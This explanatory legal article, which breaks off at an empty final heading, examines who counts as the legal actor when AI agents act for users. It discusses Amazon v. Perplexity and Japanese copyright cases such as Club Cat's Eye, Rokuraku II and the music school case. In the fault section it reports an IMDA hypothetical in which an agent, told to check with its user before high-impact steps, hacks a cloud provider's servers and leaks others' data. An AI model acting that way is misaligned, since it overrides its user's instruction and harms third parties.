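# Who legally counts as the actor when an AI agent carries out a user's instruction

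## What turns on who the actor is?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a user's goal by itself, taking steps such as browsing, buying or sending messages. Some of those steps break the law or cause harm. For example, an agent may copy articles that the user had no right to copy, or enter a website whose owner has banned automated visitors. A court must then decide whether to treat this as the act of the user who gave the instruction, the business that ran the agent or the company that built it.

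Courts have faced the same kind of question with older machines. Japanese courts often apply the karaoke doctrine, which treats a business as the actor if it controls the act and profits from it, even when a customer presses the button. American and European courts more often ask who acted directly and who only helped. There are few rulings on AI agents so far. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court noted "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for agents.

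Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warn that US law may not cover agents that go rogue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

### From the user's instruction to the third party

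*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares AI systems with vending machines. A vending machine also works without a clerk, but its programmer decided in advance what each button does. Neither the company that builds an AI system nor the business that runs it fixes all of its behaviour beforehand. This is true of chatbots too, but a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before deciding whether to act on it, while an agent can carry out an instruction without that step.

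Several parties are involved when an agent carries out an instruction. The developer builds the model or the agent software. The deployer is the business that runs the agent or offers it to users, and it may also be the developer. The user gives the instruction. The third party is whoever else the agent's act affects, such as the owner of a website it visits.

Real supply chains are longer. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities and industry, lists four kinds of company that would all count as developers on the definition above: those that supply the model, the tools the agent uses, or a platform for building agents, and those that assemble the finished agent. Each controls something different. The company that trains the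 model shapes its basic behaviour but knows little about how people will use it, while a deployer knows much more about the use but has fewer ways to change the model. These companies can divide the risk among themselves by contract, but the third party usually hasn't signed those contracts and so cannot enforce them.

Even a single click can involve several possible actors. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's description of how this works in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. The user asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The request comes from the user, the directions come from the company's servers, and the visit to Amazon takes place through the user's browser,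 so a court can't determine which person acted just by tracing the signals.

The chain can also grow while the agent is working. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which one agent breaks a request into subtasks and passes them to agents from other companies. Company X's agent may hand work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, without any human having chosen that combination. The deployer may not know which agents took part, so it is safer to examine each act separately than to look for one person responsible for the whole job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists questions to answer for each act, including which legal person the agent acts for, whether that person had authority for the act, and who is liable for any loss.

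### Why the software cannot be the defendant

In most legal systems, only a legal person can owe a duty, have an intention that counts in law, or pay damages. Legal persons are human beings, companies and other bodies that the law recognises. AI agents are not legal persons, and an article in the Solicitors Journal explains that they cannot own property, make contracts in their own right or be liable. Even if a claimant won a judgment against an agent, it would have no property from which to pay damages.

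In agency law, an agent is a person who deals with third parties on behalf of someone else, the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model cannot consent to this role, so it is not an agent in the legal sense. The same work still treats the software as the deployer's instrument, and expects courts to hold the deployer bound if it configured the software, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on the deployer's behalf.

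Some scholars would prefer to make the software a legal person. Herbosch cites a 2021 proposal by Alicia Lai to give AI legal personhood modeled on that of companies. But the lawyers in IMDA's group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons and that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable. Personhood would also do little for an injured party unless a human or company provided money to cover the software's liabilities, which leaves the question of who that should be.

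Courts therefore look for a person behind the machine, and they did so well before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine, the contract was between the customer and the car park's operator. With an AI agent, finding that person is easiest when the agent does what the instruction says, because its conduct then carries out the intention of whoever gave the instruction. A court can "look through" the agent to that person, in the words of the IMDA paper. It is harder when the agent departs from the instruction or carries it out in an unexpected way, because there may be no human who intended that step.

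### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is for one's own act, while secondary liability is for helping, inducing or profiting from another person's wrongful act. The actor is the person the law treats as having done the act, whoever or whatever physically did it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two forms of secondary liability in US copyright law. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have applied it to the owner of an entertainment venue where performers played music without permission. The owner need not know about the particular infringement. Contributory infringement applies to a defendant who intentionally induces or encourages someone else to infringe.

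Both forms depend on someone else having acted unlawfully. If the user of a copying service did nothing unlawful, the company that helped is not liable for infringement unless the court decides that the company itself made the copy.

### What the answer changes

**Intent and knowledge.** A copyright owner has to prove intent in a claim for contributory infringement but not in one for direct infringement, as Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) explains. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving some subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Cox's knowledge was not enough to prove intent for contributory infringement. The music companies needed to show that Cox had induced the infringement or tailored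 its service to it. They would not have needed to prove intent if Cox had counted as the one copying the songs.

Some laws require intent even from the direct actor, so the choice of actor determines whose intention the court examines. One example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information from it. The claimant must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

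When software carries out a transaction, it may be unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020 that the IMDA paper discusses, a technical failure at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the deals and argued that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the other side's programmer knew when writing the program and found no such knowledge. The dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may make choices that its programmer never considered, so the majority's test may be hard to apply to it.

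**Private copying.** Some copying is lawful because a private person does it for personal use. In its 1984 *Sony* decision, about the Betamax video recorder, the US Supreme Court accepted that people could noncommercially record a television broadcast at home to watch later. Suppose a company keeps the recorders on its own premises and a subscriber starts a recording through a website. If the subscriber makes the copy, it looks much like home taping, and the company has helped with something lawful. If the company makes the copy, it is copying programmes for paying customers, and an exception for private use may not cover it.

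An **injunction** is a court order to do or stop doing something. In March 2026 a federal district court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop. The Ninth Circuit vacated that order in August because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The distinction matters because an order against the company can stop the agent for all its users, while an order against one user stops only that user.

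US copyright owners can ask for statutory damages without proving their actual loss. A court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Few individual users could pay that for hundreds of works, so a copyright owner has a good reason to argue that the company behind the agent was the actor.

### Who acted, who was at fault and who should bear the loss

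Who acted and who is at fault are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Someone who copies a protected work in good faith has acted and may be liable, although few people would blame them. A company can be at fault without being the actor, for instance if it sells an agent without reasonable safeguards and a customer then uses it to do harm.

After a court finds one party liable, the loss can still shift to another. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives the example of an NHS trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool, where a fault in the tool harms a patient. They prepared the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, which published it in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*,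 the statement takes the view that the trust could be liable to the patient even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. The patient has a claim against the trust regardless of how much the trust recovers.

There may also be nobody at fault. IMDA's group considered a case where a user, Alice, asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The document with her details is offline and Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks into the cloud provider's servers to get it, and other people's data leaks. The group thought this could have happened even if every party in the chain had taken reasonable care. A rule based on fault would then leave the loss with the victims.

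A legislature could instead impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the damage it caused whether or not it was careless. The group discussed a version in which one company, chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm, compensates the victims first and then recovers money from the others. The group's arguments for and against this version do not depend on who the actor was. Supporters thought it would spare victims a long technical dispute over whose component went wrong. Opponents objected that it would treat companies that invested in testing and safeguards the same as those that did not.

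### An example: 400 reports

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to collect a year of reports from a subscription site and put them in a shared folder. The site bans automated access. The agent copies 400 reports. The facts can vary in four ways:

- Version A: the user orders the agent to get round the ban. The developer runs the agent on its own servers.
- Version B: the user states only the aim, and the agent chooses the means. The developer again runs the agent on its own servers.
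- Version C: the user states only the aim, as in version B, but the software and the model run on the user's own machine.
- Version D: the user states only the aim, and a business that did not develop the agent offers it to its customers under its own name.

Versions A and B differ in who chose to get round the ban. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a user who gives an agent a general instruction to get speaking opportunities and meetings at Davos. The agent finds contacts, negotiates with them and agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. In version C, the developer's servers play no part in the individual steps. In version D, a deployer sits between the developer and the user, and the customers may never have heard of the developer.

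In all four versions the agent does at least three things that could be unlawful: it enters the site, copies the reports, and puts the copies where other people can open them. The actor need not be the same person for each. If US copyright law applied and each report counted as a separate infringed work, statutory damages for the 400 reports would be between $300,000 and $12 million, or up to $60 million if the infringement was wilful.

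## When does Japanese law treat the operator of a facility as the one who acts?

### Singing in a karaoke bar

Japan's Supreme Court decided *Club Cat's Eye* on 15 March 1988. The defendants owned snack bars, which in Japan are small bars with hostesses, and had installed karaoke equipment and tapes of copyrighted songs. The staff ran the machine, gave customers a list of songs and a microphone, and encouraged them to sing in front of the other guests. Hostesses often sang too, alone or with a customer. The owners had no permission for the singing, and the organisation that managed the copyrights sued them. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the judgment in English.

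The owners were responsible for the hostesses' singing because the hostesses worked for them. Their responsibility for a customer who sang alone was less obvious, but the Court held that, for the purposes of copyright law, this was equivalent to the owners singing. The customer sang under their management, because staff invited the customer to sing and ran the machine, and the customer could choose only from the songs on the owners' tapes. The owners also used the singing to create an atmosphere that would attract customers and raise profits. These considerations became the two factors of the karaoke doctrine: management and control, and profit.

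The owners also pointed out that the copyright holders had already received fees for making the tapes. The Court answered that those fees covered the recording of the music. At the time, people could freely replay a lawful recording, but singing along to it was a different use and needed separate permission.

Justice Masami Ito agreed that the owners should pay. But he found it "too fictional" to say that they were singing when only a customer sang, because customers had no duty to sing and did so freely. He would have treated playing the tape as the infringing performance, so the Court would not have had to attribute one person's singing to another. This approach required him to argue that the exemption for replaying recordings did not cover karaoke in a business, since nobody had foreseen karaoke machines when the law was written.

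Copyright owners have a practical reason to prefer the majority's approach: they can hardly identify and sue countless individual customers, as the legal column *知財法務の勘所Ｑ＆Ａ（第39回）* (2020) explains. The law professor 宮脇 gives a legal reason in *著作権法上の行為主体*. On the usual understanding of the Japanese statute, a court can grant an injunction only against someone who infringes or is likely to infringe, and only the actor infringes. A copyright owner who wants to stop a whole service must therefore show that its operator is the actor. A court can find that the operator's own conduct amounts to copying or performing. It can also accept that the customer acted but treat the customer's act as the operator's, as the Supreme Court did in *Club Cat's Eye*.

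### From the bar to the server

Lower courts later applied the doctrine to online services, where no staff were present with the user. An early example was File Rogue, a free file-swapping service that MMO Japan launched in November 2001. It closed in April 2002 after a preliminary court order. The Japan Times' *Online music service to shut down* (2002) described the order as the first legal decision in Japan against such a service.

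Users of File Rogue installed the company's software and put files in a shared folder on their own computers. When they connected to the company's central server, it collected the file names and added them to a searchable list. Another user could search for a singer or song and click on a result, and the file then went directly from one user's computer to the other's without passing through the server. By December 2001, about 42,000 people had registered. The record industry examined a random sample of 306 music files on the service and judged that 296 were copies of commercial recordings.

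The record companies relied on their right to control "making transmittable", which means putting a recording where the public can fetch it online. In a January 2003 interim judgment (*平成１４年(ワ)第４２４９号著作隣接権侵害差止等請求事件*), the Tokyo District Court accepted that the company had not physically placed any file in a folder or connected any user's computer. To decide whether the company was still the actor, the court weighed the nature of the service, the company's control over what users did, and its profit.

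The court found that the company controlled the file sharing because nobody could share files through the service without the company's software, server and search function. The company objected that the users alone chose which songs to share. In *Club Cat's Eye*, the owners had at least supplied the tapes from which customers chose. The court held that the users' choice did not change its finding. As for profit, the service was free and earned only a little from advertising, but the company planned to charge for it later, and a larger supply of songs would attract more customers by then. The court therefore held that MMO Japan was the infringer.

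This was a much looser idea of control than in *Club Cat's Eye*, where the staff had operated the machine for each song. File Rogue's users only depended on a system that the company had built. Users depend on almost every internet company in that way, so the court's reasoning on control could have applied to nearly all of them.

The Tokyo High Court dealt with this problem in March 2005, in a parallel case that JASRAC, a Japanese society that manages music copyrights, had brought against the same company. In its judgment, Courts in Japan's *平成１６年（ネ）第４０５号 著作権侵害差止等請求控訴事件*, it held that a general risk of unlawful use does not make the provider of an online service the infringer. File Rogue was different because several things came together:

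- The service was by its nature likely to lead to one particular kind of infringement, the swapping of commercial recordings.
- The company expected this and offered the service anyway. Its president had predicted on television that users would swap about a million songs in a year.
- The company had control, since it could recognise most of the infringing files by their names, block them and ban users.
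- The company stood to gain financially.

The court contrasted File Rogue with internet providers, which do not draw their customers towards swapping songs, and with search engines, which are not designed for exchanging files. It upheld the main orders in the District Court's final judgment (Courts in Japan, *平成１４年(ワ)第４２３７号著作権侵害差止等請求事件*). These required the company and its president to pay 34.5 million yen, and required the company to keep the listed songs out of the service by filtering for title and artist.

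File Rogue's users were infringing copyright themselves, but the users of MYUTA, a storage service for mobile phones, seemed much more innocent. They converted songs from their own CDs with the company's software, uploaded them to its server and downloaded them to their own phones. The system linked one computer to one phone, and no other user could open the files. JASRAC demanded that the company stop, so the company suspended its free trial and asked the Tokyo District Court to declare that JASRAC had no right to an injunction.

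The company compared its server to a bank's safe deposit box, in which customers store their own property. JASRAC compared the service to a shop that copies recordings for its customers. In May 2007, in Courts in Japan's *平成１８年（ワ)第１０１６６号 著作権侵害差止請求権不存在確認請求事件* (2007), the court dismissed the claim and held that the company made the copies on the server. It gave six reasons:

- Copying to the server was an unavoidable and very important part of the service.
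- The company owned the server and managed it.
- Users needed the company's software, which worked only after the server had authenticated them.
- The company had designed the software and the server to make the copy together.
- Most people would have found it technically difficult to get the songs onto their phones without such a service.
- Users chose the songs and started the process, but the company had fixed all the technical conditions, and the copying took place entirely on its server.

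The court also noted that the company planned to charge for the service. Unlike the High Court in *File Rogue*, it did not base its finding on any tendency of the service to make users infringe. The choice of actor may have decided whether there was any infringement, because only the users could easily have relied on the exception for private copying.

### Rokuraku II: a recorder in Japan and a viewer abroad

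The Supreme Court returned to the question on 20 January 2011 in *Rokuraku II*. An electronics company made a pair of linked recorders that let people outside Japan watch Japanese television. The main recorder stayed in Japan, and the viewer kept the secondary one. According to the English translation from WIPO, the system worked as follows:

1. The viewer used the secondary recorder to request a programme.
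2. The request went over the internet to the main recorder in Japan.
3. An antenna fed broadcasts into the main recorder continuously. When the request arrived, the recorder automatically copied the programme and sent the file to the secondary recorder.
4. The viewer played the programme.

The company began renting out the recorders in about March 2005. Customers paid 3,150 yen to register, then 8,925 yen a month for both recorders, or 6,825 yen a month for the main recorder if they had bought the secondary one, according to a translation by SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre. Ten broadcasters sued, arguing that the company was copying their programmes. The company replied that its customers made the copies and that they did so lawfully, for private use.

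The lower courts disagreed. *ロクラク事件（知財高裁判決）について* (奥村, 2009), a seminar paper, reproduces long passages from both judgments. In 2008 the Tokyo District Court applied the karaoke doctrine and found that the company made the copies. The company had tuned the main recorders to local channels in advance, and its mail server handled the requests. It had also encouraged customers to leave the main recorder in its care, for example by waiving a 100,000 yen deposit. The court ordered the company to stop the copying, dispose of the main recorders and pay damages.

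In January 2009 the Intellectual Property High Court reversed this decision. Even assuming that the company controlled the places where it kept the main recorders, the court held that the users made the copies. It reasoned that a person could lawfully keep a main recorder at home in Japan and watch the recordings abroad. By looking after the machine for that person, the company merely provided an environment that made lawful copying easier. The broadcasters pointed out that users could record only the channels available where the company kept the machines, but the court said that any television tuner has this limit. The court treated the monthly fee as rent for the equipment because it stayed the same however much a customer recorded, and found that the broadcasters had not shown that it was also a payment for copies. The court added that lawful private copying did not become unlawful just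 because more people did it.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the High Court's judgment. It said that courts should consider factors such as what is copied, how, and the nature and extent of each party's involvement. For services that supply copies of broadcasts, it held that the operator makes the copy if it feeds the broadcasts from an antenna into recording equipment under its management and control, and the equipment records automatically on request, even if the user makes that request.

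The Court based its reasoning on what the operator does before the user presses the button. An operator that receives the broadcast and feeds it into the machine carries out an essential part of the copying, rather than just setting up conditions that make copying easier. Without that step, the user's request would produce no recording.

The Court referred to what the operator does at the time of copying and under its own management. The operator in the Court's rule is still receiving the broadcast and feeding it into the machine when the request arrives, whereas a shop that sells someone a recorder has finished its part before the copying begins. It can't be enough that the copying would have been impossible without the company, since that is also true of the recorder's manufacturer and the electricity supplier.

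This argument also differs from the one in *Club Cat's Eye*. The Court treated something the operator itself did as copying, rather than saying that the user made the copy and then equating the user's act with the company's. Its reasoning also did not mention profit. A law firm newsletter, Anderson Mori & Tomotsune's *Japan IP Enforcement & Transactions Newsletter* (2011), describes the judgment as the first in which the Supreme Court expressly stated how to identify the person who uses a work. In the United States, an appeals court had reached the opposite result on a cable company's remote recorders in *Cablevision* (2008).

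The Supreme Court did not decide whether this company had made the copies. The High Court had only assumed that the company controlled the premises and had made no finding about who managed the main recorders, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for that finding. If a customer kept and looked after the main recorder at a relative's house, the company would not be feeding broadcasts into a machine under its own control, so the Court's rule would not cover that recorder.

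### Justice Kanetsuki on the karaoke doctrine

Justice Seishi Kanetsuki agreed with the judgment and wrote a separate opinion on the karaoke doctrine. The other four judges did not join that opinion. Lower courts had often used the doctrine, but critics complained that its legal basis and scope were unclear. Kanetsuki thought it was a mistake to treat the doctrine as a special theory.

Kanetsuki argued that to decide who "reproduces" or "performs" a work, courts must consider the social and economic setting in which the work is used, as well as who makes the physical movements. They must not, however, stray far from the ordinary meaning of the words in the statute. He regarded this as ordinary legal interpretation. Control and profit therefore matter in most cases but are not fixed requirements, and the factors can vary with the type of act.

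Kanetsuki then applied this approach to the recorders. The High Court had stressed that users freely chose what to record. He thought this argument was weak even if one looked only at the physical process, because someone also had to receive the broadcast and feed it into the machine. Economically, he reasoned, people living abroad would find it troublesome and expensive to keep a recorder running in Japan, and the business existed because the company did this for them. He therefore considered the company's management of the machines too important to dismiss as background support.

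He also disagreed with the High Court about the fees. The service would have been worthless without television programmes, so he thought it natural to conclude that customers were paying to record and watch them. But in his view, if the company managed and controlled the main recorders, that was enough to make it the one who copied, whether or not it profited from the copying.

His opinion makes the doctrine easier to justify but harder to apply, because a business can't just check whether it meets two requirements. Still, Anderson Mori & Tomotsune thought a major change in the lower courts unlikely, since Kanetsuki had accepted that control and profit are usually important. The karaoke doctrine did survive. The Tokyo District Court referred to both the doctrine and *Rokuraku II* in the *Music School* case in 2020, according to APAA (2023), an association of patent attorneys.

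### Maneki TV: who transmits to the public?

Two days before *Rokuraku II*, on 18 January 2011, the Supreme Court decided a case about a similar service, Maneki TV, which let customers watch Japanese television live over the internet. The service used equipment that Sony sold to the public. According to Aoyama & Partners' *IP Court Case Summary* (2011), a base station with a television tuner turned the broadcast into digital data and sent it over the internet to the customer's own screen. Customers owned their base stations, but the company, Nagano Shokai, kept them on its premises and connected them to its antenna and the internet.

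In this case, the broadcasters relied on their rights over transmission to the public and over making broadcasts transmittable, rather than complaining of copying. The court therefore had to decide who was transmitting and whether the recipients were "the public".

Nagano Shokai had a plausible defence because each base station could send a programme only to the one screen paired with it, which looked like a private connection between a customer and their own machine. The lower courts agreed, and the company won at every stage from August 2006 to December 2008 (吉澤, 2012, *知っておきたい最新著作権判例*).

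The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the person who transmits is whoever enables the device to send information automatically on request. If information flows into the device continuously, that person is whoever feeds it in, as the official summary on WIPO's website also states. Nagano Shokai looked after the base stations in its office and had connected them to its antenna so that they received broadcasts continuously. It was therefore the one transmitting, even though the customers owned the base stations and chose what to watch.

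Because Nagano Shokai was the transmitter, the Court considered whether the customers were members of the public in relation to the company. Anyone could sign up, whatever their previous relationship with the company, so the customers were unspecified people and counted as the public. If the customers had been the transmitters, they would have been sending programmes to themselves. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune note that the service had 74 users, but that on this reasoning even a single user could be the public. The Court sent this case back to the High Court as well.

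Whether the viewers were the public did not matter in *Rokuraku II*, because the broadcasters complained that the company copied their programmes. The Supreme Court also applied a more open test in that case, weighing several factors, whereas in *Maneki TV* it relied on the statutory definition of automatic transmission. In both cases, the court nevertheless gave great weight to who fed the broadcasts into the machine.

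### The factors a Japanese court would weigh

A company does not always become the actor when someone uses its equipment to infringe. In November 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered the American company Cloudflare, which had provided content delivery services to a pirate website, to pay about 500 million yen. According to Monolith Law Office, the court held Cloudflare liable for aiding the infringement, a form of secondary liability.

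The courts developed the approach in this section in copyright cases, and they have not given the factors fixed weights. A court deciding whether the operator or the user is the actor would consider:

- **The type of act.** The court starts from what the statute means by copying, performing or transmitting. A claim about transmission to the public also requires it to decide whether the recipients are the public.
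- **The essential step.** The court asks who carries out the part of the process without which the user's instruction would achieve nothing. Since 2011 this has been a strong argument against an operator that performs the step itself while the service is running.
- **Management and control of the equipment.** Relevant facts include who houses and maintains the machines, who sets the technical conditions and who can block a user or a file. An operator can have control over a machine that belongs to the customer.
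- **The user's choices.** It helps the operator if users decide freely what to copy or watch. But this did not save the operators of File Rogue or MYUTA, and the Supreme Court did not think it decisive in *Rokuraku II*.
- **What the user could do alone.** An operator looks more like the actor if its customers would find it difficult or expensive to get the same result without it.
- **The nature of the service.** The court may ask whether the service is likely to lead to a particular kind of infringement and whether the operator expected this. This mattered most in *File Rogue*, where the operator never handled the music itself.
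- **Profit.** Advertising, planned charges and the customers whom the activity attracts can all count. In Kanetsuki's view a court can do without this factor if the operator's control is clear enough.

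## Where does the Japanese rule stop, and what do its critics say?

### Teachers and students at a music school

In 2017 JASRAC prepared to charge music schools for songs played in lessons. A group of 251 operators, including companies linked to the instrument makers Yamaha and Kawai, asked the Tokyo District Court to declare that they owed nothing. As Hatazoe (2023) explains in *Music Schools v. JASRAC*, the right JASRAC relied on covers only public performances, so the courts had to decide who was performing and whether the listeners were the public.

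In February 2020 the District Court held that the schools were the performers of all the music played in lessons, whether a teacher or a student was playing. SOFTIC's seminar slides list the five factors the court weighed: how the pieces were chosen, how they were played, the school's involvement, the facilities and the profit. The teacher, whom the court equated with the school, chose the pieces and directed the student's playing. The school usually supplied the room and equipment, and the court thought that part of the lesson fee was in substance payment for the music. The court rejected the schools' argument that they could not be liable for a student's playing unless that playing was itself an infringement.

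The Intellectual Property High Court (2021) distinguished between teachers' playing and students' playing. Teachers played because their contracts required it, under the school's instruction and supervision. They had some freedom in how they taught, but they could not refuse to teach. The court therefore treated the school as the performer when a teacher played. It counted the students as the public because anyone could sign up.

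Students owed the school only their fees. They had no duty to play well or to improve, and the school could encourage them to play but not force them. The school chose the pieces and provided rooms and instruments, but the court regarded this as mere preparation and noted that some lessons took place in students' homes. JASRAC compared the students to karaoke customers, but the court answered that karaoke could not happen at all without the bar's room and equipment.

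The High Court also reasoned that students play so that the teacher can hear and guide them. If the school were the performer, its audience would be the teacher, who stands for the school, so the school would be playing to itself and not to the public.

Both sides appealed, but the Supreme Court agreed to hear only JASRAC's argument about the students. The ruling on teachers became final without the Supreme Court giving a view on it. On 24 October 2022, in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking a declaratory judgment of non-existence of claims* (2022), five judges unanimously held that the schools are not the actors when students play. They gave four reasons:

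- **Purpose.** Students play in order to learn, and the piece is only a means to that end.
- **No need for the teacher.** A student's playing is complete without any act by the teacher. An accompaniment or a recording only assists it.
- **Voluntary playing.** The teacher chooses pieces and gives instructions, but this helps students reach their own goal, and nobody forces them to play.
- **Fees.** Students pay for teaching, not for playing the pieces.

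The Court said that the precedents JASRAC had cited concerned different facts. Its reasons compare with those in *Rokuraku II*, the case about recorders that let viewers abroad watch Japanese television, as follows:

| Factor | *Rokuraku II* (2011) | *Music School* (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| General test | What is copied, how, and each party's involvement | Purpose and manner of the playing, and the operator's involvement |
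| Essential step | The operator feeds the broadcast into the recorder, and without this the user's request achieves nothing | The student plays, and the playing needs no act by the teacher |
| User's choice | The user picks the programme, but the operator can still be the copier | The student plays voluntarily, even though the teacher picks the piece |
| Operator's support | More than preparing an environment for copying | Accompaniment, choice of pieces and guidance only help the student |
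| Purpose | Not on the Court's list | Learning to play |
| Payment | Not part of the Court's reasoning | The fees pay for teaching |

The essential step explains much of the difference between these two results. It is less useful for distinguishing the students from the customers in *Club Cat's Eye*, because those customers could also have sung without a machine, though that would not have been karaoke.

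Yoshiyuki Tamura (2023), a law professor at the University of Tokyo, thinks the Court decided the case on the purpose of the playing. A music school controls its students at least as closely as a bar controls its singers, since the teacher usually decides which piece to play and which part of it. On his reading, the Court treated this close direction as help with learning because the student was playing to learn. He expects the same result for singing, guitar and dance lessons. The result could change if a school organises a public recital, or attracts students by promising to teach them a particular song, because part of the fee might then be for the playing itself.

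Tamura also expects lower courts to stop using the language of the karaoke doctrine, since the Supreme Court treated neither of the doctrine's two factors as a requirement. *Club Cat's Eye* still stands as a decision on its facts, because only the Supreme Court's Grand Bench could overrule it.

### A business that scans its customers' books

A customer's freedom to choose did not help a book-scanning company in an IP High Court judgment of 22 October 2014, which is on the Courts in Japan website. The company turned paper books into electronic files for 200 yen each, or more for long books. Customers posted their books to the company or had an online shop send them directly. Staff cut off the bindings, scanned the pages, checked every page by eye and uploaded the file for the customer to download.

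Seven novelists and manga creators sued. In 2011, they had been among 122 authors who told about 100 scanning businesses that they did not permit scanning. The company replied that it would not scan these authors' books, but over the following 16 months scanned 557 books by the seven.

The company argued that the customer made the copy. It said that choosing, buying and sending in the book were the essential steps, because nothing could happen until the customer had done them. It described itself as the customer's "hands and feet" and compared itself to a printer working for a publisher.

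The court accepted that someone may count as the actor if they control another person so closely that they use them as if they were their own hands and feet. But these customers had no part in the scanning. They used a service on the company's terms, and choosing or mailing a book is not copying it. The court rejected the comparison with a printer because the company advertised to the public, checked titles and authors, and could easily tell whether a scan would infringe. It upheld an injunction and awarded each author 100,000 yen towards legal costs.

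This case required much less legal construction than *Club Cat's Eye*, because the company's own staff did the copying. It matters because the court rejected the defence that a business carrying out orders for the public is its customers' instrument simply because they decide what it works on. A shop that only provides a cutter and a scanner for customers to use themselves is in a different position, and Tamura (2014) treats it as a separate type of business.

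### Why the courts did not simply hold the helper liable

Japanese courts could have treated many of these operators as helpers. Under the Civil Code, someone who aids or encourages an infringement can owe damages together with the infringer. Tamura gives two reasons why copyright owners wanted more.

On the usual reading of Article 112 of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can get an injunction only against the actor. The Act lists the acts that infringe, and in principle an owner can stop only those (Maeda, 2011). Helping someone else infringe is generally not on the list. Patent law has rules on indirect infringement, but for a long time the Copyright Act had no comparable civil provision. In 2020 the legislature added one for websites and apps that collect links to pirated works, but it doesn't cover most other helpers.

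Some judges read Article 112 more broadly. In *Hit One* (2003), the Osaka District Court applied it to a business that supplied karaoke bars that were performing music unlawfully. In 2005, the same court applied it by analogy in a case about television recording equipment for blocks of flats. On the traditional view, however, a helper is liable only for damages.

The other reason is that a helper is liable only if someone else has acted unlawfully, and people who copy for private use or perform without profit often don't infringe, because exceptions cover them. When a court treats the operator as the actor, it applies those exceptions to the operator instead, and a commercial operator usually doesn't qualify.

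### Winny: when the maker of a tool is guilty of aiding

Someone who releases software but doesn't run the service has little control over each use, so a court is more likely to ask whether they aided the users. The Supreme Court considered this in a criminal case against Isamu Kaneko, a University of Tokyo researcher who wrote the file-sharing program Winny. Unlike File Rogue, Winny had no central server. Users' computers exchanged files with one another, and the program made it hard to trace the sender.

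In September 2003 one user made 25 video games available through Winny, and another made two films available. The Japan Times' *Absurd arrest rectified* (2011) reports that police arrested Winny's developer, Kaneko, in May 2004, and that the Kyoto District Court fined him 1.5 million yen in December 2006 for aiding the two users. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009. It held that a developer is guilty of aiding only if he recommends that people use the software exclusively or mainly for unlawful purposes.

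In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), the judges upheld the acquittal by four to one but found the High Court's test too narrow. They also wanted to avoid an excessive chilling effect on software development. A general possibility of misuse is therefore not enough for guilt, even if the developer knows of it and someone does infringe. The Court held that the developer aids infringement in two situations:

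- The developer knows of and accepts a specific and immediate risk of infringement, and that infringement takes place.
- It is highly probable that a wide range of people will use the software to infringe, too many to dismiss as exceptions. The developer knows and accepts this, and someone does infringe. The nature of the software, its actual use and the way the developer distributes it all bear on this probability.

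Winny met the objective part of the second test. About 40% of the files on the network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission, and anyone could download the program. But the majority was not satisfied that Kaneko knew misuse had become so common. He had repeatedly told users not to exchange illegal files, and he seemed mainly interested in whether the technology would work.

Justice Takehiko Otani dissented on this point. Kaneko had read magazine articles about the misuse and had himself downloaded many files that were probably copyrighted. Otani thought the warnings suggested that Kaneko recognised the danger, and Kaneko had kept distributing the program without doing anything else to prevent misuse.

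The disagreement shows how much the outcome depended on the developer's state of mind. Prosecutors had to prove intent, but a copyright owner who sues for damages can rely on negligence, as the authors did against the scanning company. *Winny* therefore does not settle when a developer has to pay compensation.

### The criticisms and the replies

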